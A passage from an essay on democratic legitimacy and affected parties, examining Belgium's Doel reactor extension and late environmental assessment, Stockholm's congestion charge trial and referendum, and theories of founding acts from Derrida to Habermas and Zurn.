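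The EU court had allowed such a reprieve only if a country faced a genuine and serious threat to its electricity supply that it could not avert by other means, such as imports. The reprieve could last only as long as strictly necessary to correct the breach. The associations argued that Belgium faced no such threat. They said the country had never had a blackout, had never used the emergency reserve it set up in 2014, and would be able to import more electricity through three planned cross-border power lines. If the Belgian court granted a reprieve, they wanted it to last a year at most.

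The judges were not persuaded. The two reactors supplied 866 megawatts, and the grid operator, Elia, expected the country to be about 1,000 megawatts short between 2022 and 2025. The energy regulator thought Elia's estimates too high but still forecast a large shortfall in 2025. Members of parliament had heard in the 2015 debates that a one-hour power cut on a working day would cost about €120 million. The judges added that the lack of a blackout so far did not make the threat any less real or serious. This reasoning about risk is sound, but it also supports the neighbours, because it implies that people over the border can have something at stake in a reactor even if it never fails.

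The EU court's concession caused some unease among lawyers. *Fear of the Dark?*, a commentary on the ruling, describes the court as adding electricity shortage to the reasons that justify approving projects after the fact. Strictly, the shortage justified keeping the reactors running while Belgium carried out the missing assessment. Earlier case law already allowed the assessment to be done late.

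### Regularisation and the biogas plants

In EU environmental law, *regularisation* means assessing a project after its approval when the law required the assessment beforehand. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the conditions for this in *Comune di Corridonia and Others v Provincia di Macerata* (2017), a case about two Italian plants that made electricity from biogas.

In October 2011 the company VBIO1 asked the province of Macerata whether its planned plant in the town of Corridonia needed an assessment. Before the province answered, the region changed its law to exempt plants below a certain capacity, so the province closed the file and the region approved the plant. The town sued, and in October 2013 a court annulled the permit because the exemption conflicted with EU law. VBIO1 shut the plant and repeated its request. The province now required an assessment, and in July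 2014 concluded that the plant met environmental standards. Another company's plant in nearby Loro Piceno had a similar history. Both towns went back to court, and Corridonia argued that assessing a finished plant could not satisfy the requirement to assess it beforehand.

The EU court's reasoning, which the Hof van Justitie's *Arrest van het Hof (Eerste kamer)* (2017) gives in Dutch, begins with the purpose of the rule. Authorities must consider the effects of a project as early as possible, so that they can prevent pollution instead of fighting it later. The legislation does not specify what should happen when they fail to do this, but member states have a general duty to undo the unlawful consequences. They can, for instance, withdraw or suspend the permit until someone has done the assessment. They must also compensate for any harm the omission caused. A late assessment is compatible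 with these duties on two conditions. The *no-evasion condition* is that the national rules must not give anyone a way to get round EU law. The *past-effects condition* is that the assessment must cover what the plant has done since its completion as well as what it will do in future. (These names are only for convenience.)

Two sets of national rules have already failed the no-evasion condition. Ireland let developers obtain permission after building, without having to show exceptional circumstances, and gave it the same force as ordinary permission. In an Austrian case, the EU court held that a project could not count as assessed merely because the deadline for challenging it had passed. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU delivers judgment affirming the approach to regularisation of EIA development* quotes from the judgment that regularisation "should remain the exception".

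The Italian companies seemed likely to pass this test. They had asked for an examination at the proper time, the authorities had refused under rules that a court struck down only later, and the plants had stopped operating. The EU court left the final decision to the Italian court but made clear that it saw no attempt at evasion.

### Does late approval reward skipping the early one?

Developers have little reason to wait for approval if they can always obtain it afterwards. Skipping the assessment saves time, and once a plant is built, closing it wastes the money spent on it. The two conditions address different parts of this worry.

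Under the past-effects condition, an assessment must count effects from the project's completion. This restores the comparison that the authorities should have made at the start, and it records the harm for which the state may owe compensation. A purely forward-looking assessment would take as its baseline a site that the plant has already changed. In mid-2021, such an assessment of Doel 1 would have ignored more than six of the reactor's ten extra years of operation.

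But no assessment can recover money already spent. Suppose that ten more years of electricity from the Doel reactors were worth €1,200 million after running costs, and that the environmental harm and risk over the same period came to €600 million. Both figures are invented, but the works did cost €700 million. An honest assessment in 2015 would have shown a net loss of €100 million, and parliament should have closed the reactors. After six years, with the works paid for, the remaining four would bring €480 million in benefits and €240 million in harm, so an honest assessment would support carrying on. Counting the whole ten years and the works would still show that the extension had been a mistake, but closing the reactors early would not undo the €360 million of harm from the first six years.

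Deterrence therefore has to come mainly from the no-evasion condition, whose strength depends on what happens to the plant while the authorities consider it. The Corridonia plant stood idle, so its owner bore the cost of the delay, whereas Electrabel's reactors kept running. The associations also argued that keeping the reactors open discouraged investment in replacements, so that the unlawful extension helped to create the shortage later used to excuse it. The court did not accept that Belgium could do without the reactors, and it may have been right about the supply. But it treated their output as part of the country's plan to leave nuclear power by 2025, which parliament had drawn up on the assumption that they would stay open.

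Another difference is that the Belgian parliament itself left out the assessment and would also pass the replacement law, whereas the two companies in Italy had followed rules that turned out to be invalid. A fine or a period of closure may deter a company, but a legislature loses little if it gets the electricity it wanted and must repeat a vote seven years later. The main drawbacks for parliament were years of uncertainty and the knowledge that a court might be less lenient next time.

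### Naming the affected state in advance

The associations also relied on the Espoo Convention of 1991, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders. It is one of the few legal instruments that use the word "affected" to decide who takes part. The Convention defines an affected party as a state *likely* to be affected by the cross-border impact of a proposed activity. This is an *ex ante* test, and it corresponds to the group this report calls foreseen as affected.

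The state planning the project, called the party of origin, must notify any state that it thinks may be affected, no later than it informs its own public. Nuclear power stations are on the Convention's list of activities that normally require this. If the notified state replies that it wants to take part in the assessment, its people in the areas at risk must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of the public in the party of origin. The party of origin must take due account of their comments when it decides, but they do not get a vote or a veto.

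The party of origin has an interest in notifying few states. The Convention therefore allows a state that has not been notified, but believes it is at risk, to demand information and a discussion. If the two states disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission of experts. The herders on the imagined plateau had no such way to challenge the forecasts of the commission there, though even with one, they could have used it only if they suspected the danger.

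Under Article 7, any state involved in the assessment can ask the others to decide jointly whether to monitor the project once it is under way. If the monitoring gives either side reasonable grounds to conclude that the project is causing significant harm across the border, or uncovers factors that could lead to such harm, that side must inform the other immediately. The states must then consult on measures to reduce or eliminate the harm.

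They do not have to reconsider the approval. But under the Convention, if important new information emerges after the decision and before work begins, either state can call for consultations on whether to revise the decision. Once work has started, the duty is only to deal with the effects. The drafters seem to have accepted that a finished project changes what it is reasonable to reopen, as the calculation about Doel also shows.

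Article 7 has two other limits. It concerns projects that states have already assessed under the Convention, so a government that skips the assessment also avoids any monitoring that might have followed. And on a strict reading, it serves only the states that took part. If monitoring showed that a reactor was contaminating a third country that nobody had notified, Article 7 would not make that country a party to the consultation.

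### What the late consultation could still change

Belgium consulted the public and its neighbours in 2021, as part of the assessment it had been required to carry out since 2015. Gosseries cites this as a real instance of his power-plant example.

Much of the extension was over by 2021. The table shows when each step came relative to Doel 1's ten extra years, which began on 15 February 2015.

| Step | Date | Share of Doel 1's extension already past |
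|---|---|---|
| Parliament extends the reactors' life | June 2015 | 4 months |
| Associations sue | January 2016 | almost 11 months |
| EU court finds that Belgium should have assessed first | July 2019 | 4 years 5 months |
| Constitutional Court annuls the law but keeps its effects | March 2020 | 5 years |
| Belgium consults the public and its neighbours | 2021 | about 6 years |
| Deadline for a replacement law | December 2022 | 7 years 10 months |
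| Extension ends | February 2025 | 10 years |

In 2021, Parliament could still have closed the reactors early, although this had become harder to propose because the Constitutional Court had found in March 2020 that the country could not replace their output in time. The authorities could also have tightened the operating conditions, improved monitoring, or done more for the protected bird and habitat sites next to the plant, and neighbours could have asked for better warning of an accident. But the works had already been carried out, and anyone who wrote in 2021 to say that Doel 1 and 2 should never have reopened was objecting to a decision made in 2015.

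Many neighbours did want Belgian reactors closed. According to *Белгия спря демонтирането на ядрените си реактори*, a Bulgarian news report, the German government and the city of Aachen, which is about 60 kilometres from Belgium's other nuclear plant at Tihange, had repeatedly called for this after a series of defects. These long-standing demands concerned Belgian reactors in general and did not answer the questions of 2021, but they indicate what German participants would probably have said in a consultation in 2015.

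In 2022 parliament passed the replacement law, and both reactors closed in 2025, the year that the annulled law had set. On the point that mattered most to opponents, the outcome was the same as if nobody had consulted them. This does not prove that the consultation was a sham, since the assessment may have confirmed in good faith that the remaining years were worth the risk, and comments may have influenced smaller matters such as monitoring. But the unchanged outcome gives little evidence that the neighbours had any influence, and people who had watched the reactors run for six years could reasonably doubt that they had any.

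The length of the reprieve made this worse. If the Constitutional Court had allowed one year, as the associations asked, Belgium would have had to finish by March 2021, with almost four years of Doel 1's extension still to decide. The court chose nearly three years because it thought parliament needed that long to complete the studies, public participation and consultation abroad. A careful procedure takes time, and the longer it takes while a reactor is running, the less of the extension is left to decide.

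### Missing procedure and missing people

Doel differs importantly from the imagined plateau because the people at risk could be identified from the start. In 2015 it was already foreseeable that an accident could harm people in the neighbouring Netherlands, and Belgium left them out through neglect rather than ignorance. Putting this right meant giving them the hearing they had missed.

Finding new people is a different task. The organisers of the nuclear vote had followed their procedure properly, so repeating it with the same forecasts would have left out the same people. Identifying the people on the plateau required new evidence about where the fallout had gone.

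Besides making up for the missing assessment, the past-effects condition can occasionally reveal effects that the original study would have missed, such as a contaminated well or an affected village. But regularisation applies only when somebody has broken the rules. If Belgium had carried out a flawless assessment in 2015 and an unexpected effect had appeared in 2019, there would have been nothing to regularise, and the people affected would have had to rely on monitoring or on the courts. The World Bank's Inspection Panel has the same bias towards harms that follow from a breach.

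If people across the border were entitled to a say in the extension, the 2021 consultation could help to justify the reactors' remaining years, much as a vote that included the plateau could authorise a second nuclear test. It could not give them a say over the years that had already passed. The Constitutional Court kept the law's effects for those years to protect the electricity supply. Its order settled the reactors' legal status but did not give the neighbours the say they had missed. Retroactive legitimacy would require something stronger, perhaps that the neighbours, once asked, accepted the earlier years as well. A government can invite that acceptance, but it cannot establish it through a consultation in which it remains free to overrule every objection.

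The late consultation still had some value. Without the lawsuit there would have been no assessment, and the EU court's ruling applies to other ageing plants too. In its comment *CJEU confirms that environmental impacts of life-time extensions must be assessed* (2019), the environmental law charity ClientEarth expected the ruling to have consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

Belgium may soon face the question again. Parliament abandoned the nuclear phase-out in May 2025. Only Doel 4 and Tihange 3 still run, with licences until 2035, according to TRT Haber's *Belçika nükleer santralleri kamulaştırmaya hazırlanıyor*. But the government has been negotiating to buy all seven reactors from Electrabel and its French parent, Engie. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* reports that dismantling has stopped during the talks and that people in government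 see Tihange 1 as one of the best candidates for a restart. The parties have since moved their target date for outline terms to 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

Restarting a closed reactor would be a new decision. The EU court found the risks of extending Doel 1 and 2 comparable to those of first starting them, so Belgium probably could not restart a reactor for years of further operation without an assessment. This time it would have to consult its neighbours before switching the reactor back on.

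## A trial before the vote: Stockholm's congestion charge

Belgium consulted people about the Doel reactors after more than half of the extra years had passed. In Stockholm the vote also came after the policy, but the order was deliberate. For seven months in 2006, drivers paid a congestion charge, a fee for crossing into or out of the inner city at busy times. The authorities then stopped the charge, and seven weeks later the city's voters voted on whether to bring it back. They had lived with and without the charge, so they could judge from experience whom it helped and whom it hurt.

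### A broken promise and a seven-month trial

Before the 2002 elections, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor, Annika Billström, promised no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. Opponents called for a referendum because they expected to win it. Eliasson (2014) writes in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. Eliasson is a transport economist who helped to design the charge, so he is well informed but not neutral.

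Cameras and transponders recorded cars at 18 points around the inner city on weekdays from 6.30 am to 6.30 pm. Each crossing cost between €1 and €2, depending on the time, with a limit of €6 a day. The national government paid for the trial. *The Stockholm congestion charging system*, an overview of the scheme, lists 197 new buses and 16 new bus lines among the accompanying improvements to public transport.

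The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Politicians had aimed to cut traffic across the cordon by 10 to 15 per cent. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) compared each month with the same month of 2005. Traffic fell by 28 per cent in January, when drivers seem to have overreacted, and by 20 to 22 per cent from March to May. Time lost in queues fell by 30 to 50 per cent.

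On 17 September the city voted to keep the charge, by 53 per cent to 47. *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that 14 of the 25 other municipalities in Greater Stockholm, all under centre-right control, held their own votes on a different question. The combined vote in the city and these municipalities was against the charge. But as Börjesson and colleagues point out, the municipalities that held votes were more hostile to the charge than the county as a whole, so the total exaggerates the opposition.

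The referendum was only advisory. On the same day, centre-right parties that had opposed the charge won power in the city and the country. They had promised to respect the city's vote, and the charge returned in August 2007.

### What the trial revealed

Before January 2006, planners could list only the people they expected the charge to affect. Their model forecast that traffic would fall by 16 per cent during the charged hours, which several experts thought unrealistically large. The actual fall was 20 per cent. The model's forecasts were much worse for roads further out, where queues at the edge of the inner city had been blocking other junctions. When the queues shrank, journeys became faster far from the cordon, including for some drivers who never crossed it and paid nothing. The modellers knew that their software could not represent such queues, but they needed the trial to see how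 far the benefit spread.

The trial also showed that some people who had seemed likely to be affected were not. Shopkeepers in the centre had reason to fear losing customers, and critics expected traffic to move to the ring roads. Eliasson reports that the evaluators, who produced almost 30 studies, found neither effect.

A trial like this also avoids the dispute between Miller and Arrhenius over whether to compare a policy with the past or with the other options. In Stockholm the alternative to the charge was a return to the arrangements of 2005, so comparing 2006 with 2005 did both. After the imagined nuclear test, nobody could observe what a test at the rejected site would have done. Stockholm's voters had observed both options on their ballot, though not options left off it, such as a charge on the main bypass.

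A trial can do this only if its effects appear quickly. Traffic in Stockholm fell on the first day, but seven months was too short to observe slower effects. One study estimated that the charge would prevent 25 to 30 premature deaths a year in the metropolitan area, but it calculated this from changes in air pollution rather than observed deaths. A trial of a nuclear reactor would be even less useful, because radiation-induced cancers can take decades to appear and years of safe operation would provide little evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

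A trial before a vote also requires effects that can be reversed. When the charge ended, traffic rebounded at once, but for the next year it stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level. Roadworks and faulty measuring equipment make the exact figure uncertain. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers had found alternatives they preferred, or had bought something, such as a motorcycle, that made it costly to switch back. Even a charge that the authorities could turn off overnight had lasting effects, and a trial that exposed people to something like radioactive fallout would itself cause the harm.

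Finally, the effects must be measurable. Traffic across the cordon had barely changed for about 15 years, so a sudden drop was easy to attribute to the charge. Effects on individuals were harder to trace, since drivers seem not to have noticed about three-quarters of the reduction in their own trips. Comparing conditions before and after the charge also became less useful with time. In any year 20 to 25 per cent of Stockholm's workforce starts or changes jobs, and 15 to 20 per cent of the population moves house. After a few years people have chosen homes and jobs with the charge in mind, and Börjesson and colleagues conclude that identifying winners and losers is then impossible.

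Later data can still change conclusions about how the charge affected whole groups. Studies of the early years found that it fell more heavily on the rich or was neutral between rich and poor. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) used registers covering every Swedish citizen and found that between 2018 and 2020 the charge was weakly regressive, meaning that it took a slightly larger share of low incomes. The authorities had changed the charge by then, so the findings need not conflict, but a voter in 2006 could not have counted on the early pattern lasting.

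### Who should have voted?

Arrhenius uses the referendum as an everyday example of the boundary problem. Only people living in the city could vote on whether to keep the charge, and many argued that suburban residents who regularly commuted to the centre should have had a vote too. The argument continued even though the trial had produced more evidence about who was affected than most electorates get.

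One reason is that both sides could find support in the figures. An interviewee in Streetsblog NYC's *Stockholm Votes for Congestion Charge and Its Opponents* (2006) said that suburban residents opposed the charge because they were the ones who had to pay it. Eliasson replies that people living inside the cordon paid much more on average than people outside it. Those inside also saved less time, because the worst queues ran into the city in the morning and out of it in the afternoon.

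Both claims can be true. About 330,000 people lived inside the cordon and roughly 1.7 million in the rest of the county. If each insider had paid three times as much on average as each outsider (an invented ratio), the outsiders would still have paid more than 60 per cent of the total. The average also understates what a suburban driver paid if she drove into town every working day, because it includes all her neighbours who never did.

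Giving every commuter a vote would not have matched votes to payments either. More than two-thirds of the 318,000 people who worked inside the cordon travelled in from outside it, but some of them lived elsewhere in the city and already had a vote. About 80 per cent of rush-hour travellers to and from the centre used public transport, so most commuters did not pay the charge. They had other interests, such as fuller trains and more punctual buses. Angell and Huseby's weighted votes would require a way to compare kronor with minutes saved and cleaner air, which traffic counts do not provide.

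The choice of electorate probably decided the result. The city voted yes, and surveys consistently showed support there about three points higher than in the whole county. If that gap also held on the day, a county-wide vote would have split almost evenly. Drivers who often paid the charge would probably have rejected it, since their support had been as low as 15 per cent and was only 53 per cent by 2011. The same measured effects could be used to defend each of these electorates, because the evaluation recorded what happened to people but did not establish which effects gave them a right to vote.

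Suburban drivers had some influence, because they helped elect the parliament that made the final decision. The congestion charge is a national tax under Swedish law, since a municipality may tax only its own residents. Their role in electing parliament might satisfy anyone who thinks people subject to a rule should have a say in it, but the parties' promise to follow the city's referendum left suburban votes for parliament with little effect on the charge.

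Suburban politicians had more success with the design, winning a valuable concession before the city voted. The neighbouring municipalities objected so strongly to a charge on the Essinge bypass, the only free route between the northern and southern halves of the county, that the city exempted it. Börjesson and colleagues think charging the heavily congested bypass would have increased the scheme's benefits considerably.

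### Why opinion changed

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson 2014) tracks public opinion through six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The last column excludes those who did not know.

| Survey | Area | Responses | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | county | 1,600 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | county | 1,600 | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | county | 1,600 | 53% |
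| December 2007, charge permanent | city | 3,040 | 65% |
| 2010 | city | 2,946 | 67% |
| 2011 | urban core of the county | 1,837 | 68% |

The surveys covered different areas, but Eliasson checked the results within each area and found only small differences. Leaving out the undecided makes support look stronger than it was, since more people answered "don't know" after the referendum than before. Even with them included, the share in favour rose from 30 per cent in 2005 to 57 per cent in 2011.

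The most obvious explanation for the change of opinion is better information. People doubted that the charge would work, then saw the queues shrink. *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) calls the visible improvement in travel times pivotal to the change. A 2010 study by Hårsman and Quigley also suggests that the charge's effects mattered. Districts that saved more time, or lost less from the charge, supported it more strongly, although party loyalties mattered too.

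Eliasson later concluded that information could explain only a small part of the rise in support. People's beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion became only slightly more favorable when it began, and by 2010 they had fallen back to about their 2004 level while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect.

Another explanation is that drivers adapted. They had feared major disruption but found they could rearrange their trips without much trouble. Interviews with Stockholmers support this explanation, and it may well account for some of the change in opinion among people who paid the charge. But opinion also fell before the trial and rose after it among people without a car, who had no driving habits to rearrange.

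Several studies instead attribute the rise in support to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A driver who has never paid the charge sees it as a loss and the faster journey as a gain, but once she is used to both, abolishing the charge would mean losing the faster journey. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and attributed the rise in support mainly to acceptance of the status quo, rather than to changes in underlying attitudes or a gap between the effects people expected and those they experienced.

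Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, allows a more direct test because researchers surveyed people before and after a charge began there in January 2013. Support also rose there. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) found that the main cause was status quo bias, not any substantial change in people's beliefs or related attitudes.

The Stockholm vote fits this explanation less well than the surveys do. The charge was not in force on polling day, yet 53 per cent voted to bring it back. Perhaps seven weeks without the charge was too short for people to get used to free roads again, or they felt the return of queues as a new loss. The next large rise in support, to 65 per cent, came only after the charge had become permanent.

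Eliasson also suggests, more speculatively, that people form a view of an unfamiliar policy by linking it to something they already have feelings about. Campaigners had presented the charge as an environmental measure, which won it supporters but also made it look like an attack on drivers. After the referendum, a centre-right government adopted the charge and spent the revenue on roads. Drivers could then support it without feeling that they were acting against their own interests, and no party wanted to abolish it.

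Börjesson's slides for the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, describe support as unstable and show that it fell after a later revision of the charge. The status quo explanation would predict this decline, since people who had come to accept the old charge now faced a change, but some of them may simply have disliked paying more.

### Approval that the policy helped to create

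If people come to approve of a policy partly because they are used to it, a government could impose an unpopular measure, wait for opinion to shift, and then hold a vote. The date of Stockholm's referendum probably determined its result. Going by the 2005 survey, voters would have rejected the charge by about two to one just before the trial. Whoever sets the date of a vote can influence what the voters want, just as whoever writes the list of options can shape who counts as affected.

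The earlier opinion was not necessarily the true one. Stockholmers were used to free roads in 2005, so status quo bias worked against the charge at first and in its favour later. There was no neutral time to ask them. The voters of September 2006 had experienced both arrangements, which is a reason to give their judgment more weight, though only a modest one, because people who thought the charge had achieved nothing also became more favourable to it.

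How much this matters depends on what the approval is supposed to do. If it is supposed to show that the charge was a good idea, the traffic counts are better evidence, since approval might have grown even if the queues had not shrunk. If it is supposed to authorise the charge, the main question is whether voters could refuse it. They could, because the authorities had switched the charge off, opponents had campaigned freely, and the parties had promised to respect the result. If just over 3% of voters had changed sides, the charge would probably have stayed off.

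Later polls carry less authority than the referendum, because even a narrow vote gives a policy more legitimacy than a large survey majority if voters could have rejected the policy. A survey in late 2013 found 72 per cent support, far more than the referendum, but its respondents could not stop the charge.

The same point limits how far the suburbs' eventual approval can make up for their lack of a vote in 2006. By 2011 most people in the county's urban core would have voted for the charge, which looks like the retroactive acceptance that Belgium's neighbours never gave. But the survey measured how people would vote at the time it was taken. Someone in the suburbs could like the faster roads and still think she should have had a vote in 2006.

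People's memories are also a poor guide to what they have accepted. In 2006, 29 per cent of people surveyed said that they intended to vote yes and had become more positive that year. A year later, only 13 per cent of voters remembered becoming more positive in 2006. People who have forgotten that they objected to a decision cannot knowingly accept it.

The referendum also left the trial open to complaint. Drivers had paid for seven months under a scheme the mayor had promised not to introduce, and Eliasson reports that its lack of democratic legitimacy was the opponents' most frequent argument. He thinks the referendum supplied that legitimacy. It did so for the charge that began in 2007, but voters were deciding whether the city should use the charge, not whether the government had been right to impose the trial, so they could consistently vote yes and still condemn the broken promise.

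The vote also did not cover everything that followed. The charge returned as part of a ten-year transport package worth about €10 billion, with its revenue reserved for a new motorway west of the city. The package included several projects that the Left and Green parties, the charge's original supporters, had opposed for years. People living along the motorway's route had a great deal at stake in that agreement, but they could learn nothing from the trial about how the new road would affect them.

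## Founding acts approved by the people they create

A founding act helps to create the people whose approval would justify it. Stockholm's electorate, by contrast, existed before the congestion charge trial and would have existed without it, although living with the charge changed what residents wanted. In July 1776 the delegates to the Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence "by Authority of the good People of these Colonies", but no independent American people had yet formed to give them this authority. If the delegates had it, they seem to have got it from the people their own act helped to create.

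### Who signed the Declaration?

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida examined this puzzle in a 1976 lecture at the University of Virginia. He started from J. L. Austin's distinction between *constative* utterances, which report something, such as a boiling point, and *performative* utterances, which do something, such as make a promise. Readers can check a report no matter who wrote it, but a promise binds only the person who makes it. Derrida argued that a founding document, like a promise, needs a signer.

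Derrida then asked who signed the Declaration of Independence. Thomas Jefferson drafted the text, but only as a kind of secretary to the other delegates, who cut and altered it to his distress. The delegates signed it, but as representatives of the people, which makes the people the true signer. But according to Derrida, no such people existed before the signing, at least not as a free and independent body that could appoint anyone to act for it. In his account, the signature created the people, and only then did the delegates have anyone to represent. He expressed this in the future perfect: once the people have signed, they *will have had* the right to sign.

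In the Declaration of Independence, the delegates wrote that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" independent, which is partly a report and partly a decision. Derrida thought that no research could settle whether they were reporting independence or creating it, because the founding depended on the ambiguity. If the colonists were already independent, they did not need to free themselves by declaring it, and if they were not, the delegates had no standing to declare it for them. The delegates also appealed to God as the "Supreme Judge of the world". Derrida took this as a final countersignature, sought when no human authority was left to ask.

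Levin, in *Democracy and the American Revolution*, a collection for the Declaration's 250th anniversary, points out that the Declaration's drafters did not think they were creating a people. They wrote of "one people" dissolving its ties with another. This is an objection to Derrida's argument, but he could reply that a new people would have to describe itself in just this way. A stronger objection is that by 1776 the colonists already formed a society of some kind, with elected assemblies, militias and years of shared grievances. It lacked the legal standing to make war and treaties as a state. The part of the founding that needs a retroactive justification is therefore smaller than Derrida's argument suggests, but it does not disappear.

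*Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* replies to Derrida with another of Austin's terms. A *perlocutionary* act is an effect that speakers produce in their hearers, such as persuading or alarming them. If the Declaration worked this way, the delegates could not create a people just by signing it. They needed colonists to accept the claim and fight for it, which took years, and the colonists could refuse. Many Loyalists did, and tens of thousands of them left.

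This looks like the clearest example so far of retroactive legitimacy, since the signers' authority came from something that happened after they acted. But Derrida was describing how founders claim authority, and a general who seizes power in the name of a people he plans to remake could describe his coup the same way. Kitus (2021) argues in *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida* that legitimacy undermines every attempt by law or power to found itself, which is nearly the opposite of saying that a successful founding justifies itself.

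Hannah Arendt was more hopeful in *On Revolution* (1963). She thought that the colonists' authority came from the promises they made to one another, and that their appeals to God and self-evident truth were remnants of an older belief that authority must come from above. Honig (1991), in *Declarations of Independence*, finds this dismissal careless. She thinks that Derrida better understood why founders need a fixed foundation that they cannot have, but she concludes that Arendt's theory succeeds. Arendt also held that the authority of the US Constitution lies in its capacity for amendment. On that view, later generations can approve or reject the founding and also take part in it by amending the Constitution.

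### A constitution that learns

Amendment is also central to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's reply to the American legal scholar Frank Michelman. *The Logic of Legitimacy* (Zurn 2010) sets out Michelman's problem as an endless regress. A constitution is legitimate only if the people approve it by a fair procedure. A fair procedure needs rules about who takes part and how to count votes. Those rules need democratic approval too, which requires an earlier vote under earlier rules, and so on. Whelan's difficulty about who may vote on who belongs to the electorate is one case of this regress.

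Habermas tried to escape the regress by spreading the justification over time. He treated a democratic constitution as a project that one generation begins and later generations continue, as they discover implications of the original rights that the founders missed. He called this a "self-correcting learning process" and allowed for interruptions and relapses. On this view, citizens can use imperfect procedures to improve those procedures, so the first vote doesn't have to be perfectly fair. But later citizens must be able to see the founders as engaged in the same project and judge them by standards both share.

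Zurn thinks later approval can legitimate a founding only if we treat legitimacy as an ideal that political systems approach by degrees and never fully reach, rather than as a threshold. Lawyers usually apply a threshold when they ask whether a statute was validly enacted on a particular day. Under that test, a constitution with an unjust origin is permanently defective, because its amendments draw their authority from the same defective source. To stop despots from claiming that their regimes are at an early stage of progress toward the ideal, Zurn requires evidence that a system has corrected its own failures and is likely to go on doing so.

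Honig doubts that the paradox can be solved. In *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007) she discusses a circle that Rousseau described in *The Social Contract*. Only citizens with a sense of the common good will make good laws, but only good laws could have given them that sense. She argues against Habermas and the political theorist Seyla Benhabib that nobody can resolve or manage this circle. It continues after a founding, because every generation contains children and newcomers whom existing laws have to turn into citizens. Zurn reports that elsewhere she questions whether anyone can know that later changes will count as progress and, like Alessandro Ferrara, asks how the agreements of past generations can bind people now.

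Zurn answers the doubt about progress by noting that his test relies on a system's record as well as on forecasts. But he shares some of the unease about founders. An American today might plausibly deny that she shares a project with men who excluded so many people, and he sees no reason why she must share one. He also thinks that legitimate democracies have grown from undemocratic origins, such as British rule in India and apartheid in South Africa, where no one intended to create a democracy. Zurn judges a system by how it has developed, whatever its founders intended.

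### The people excluded in 1787

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 gave enslaved people no vote, but counted three-fifths of them when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which strengthened the slave states. They also barred Congress for twenty years from ending the import of slaves, and made that clause unamendable. Women, Native Americans and many men without property had no part in the decision either. The delegates also did not follow the existing constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to consent to changes.

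Later generations removed some of these exclusions. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, the Fifteenth prohibited racial discrimination in voting in 1870, and the Nineteenth gave women the vote in 1920. Campaigners often appealed to the founders' principles. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848 rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal". This is good evidence for Habermas, since people were using those principles to correct the founders' mistakes.

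The Fifteenth and Nineteenth Amendments came too late for the people the founders had excluded. An enslaved man aged 21 when the states ratified the Constitution in 1788 would have been 103 when the Fifteenth Amendment was ratified in 1870. A woman of 21 in 1788 would have been 153 when the Nineteenth was ratified in 1920. The amendments gave the vote to their descendants and others in similar positions, but no later act could give the people excluded in 1788 a vote in the original decision.

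The history also fits the idea of self-correction less well than Zurn suggests. He describes the defeat of slavery as the result of political processes that corrected themselves, but it took a civil war, and Congress made the defeated Southern states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before it would readmit their representatives. Zurn himself notes that the amendments that followed the war were arguably illegal under the Constitution's own rules, though historians dispute this. A change that required a war is weak evidence that a constitution can correct itself.

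Progress was also uneven. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens. The amendments reversed that, but by the early twentieth century Southern states had in practice taken the vote away from most Black citizens, and Congress did not effectively restore it until 1965. If the founding owed its legitimacy to what followed, it would have lost legitimacy in 1857, gained some in 1870, lost it again by the early twentieth century and regained it after 1965, although nothing about the events of 1787 had changed. The provisional answer to the imagined nuclear vote had the same problem, because it too depended on later facts.

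The oddity disappears if the record counts towards the legitimacy of the American political system at each date. Zurn also attaches a date to judgments of legitimacy. He says that after Russia's 1996 presidential election an observer might have had good reason to expect democracy to grow there, but that later elections showed this judgment was mistaken. The new evidence corrects the observer's judgment without changing what happened in 1996. The amendments therefore strengthen the present order's claim to the obedience of people who can now vote in it. They do not show that the founders had a right to decide for those they excluded, and Zurn says they do not excuse slavery.

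Zurn is also writing about whole political systems, which can have a long history of correcting themselves. A nuclear test follows from a single decision and is over in a moment, so his argument gives the people on the imagined plateau no reason to view the vote that left them out more favorably.

It might be better to stop asking about origins. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, argues that a democracy must be able to make decisions without first debating who should make them, and without reopening them afterwards on the same ground. Following Bernard Williams, he asks whether a state can justify its power now in terms that make sense to its citizens. This is a good reason not to treat every American law since 1788 as void. But it does not vindicate the founding, because Williams allowed that a state might be unable to justify its power to some of the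 people it coerces. His example was the helots, the serfs of ancient Sparta, who could be given no reason not to revolt. Enslaved Americans in 1787 were in much the same position.

### Can one generation rule another?

Americans born long after 1787 can at least amend the Constitution they inherited. Gosseries uses this to argue that a generation cannot rule people whose lives never overlap with its own. By ruling he means both making rules and enforcing them. A state can legislate for its citizens' conduct abroad because it can punish them when they come home, or seize a house they have left behind. Legislators have no similar power over people who will live after them. He imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, the legislators who passed it will be dead and unable to stop them.

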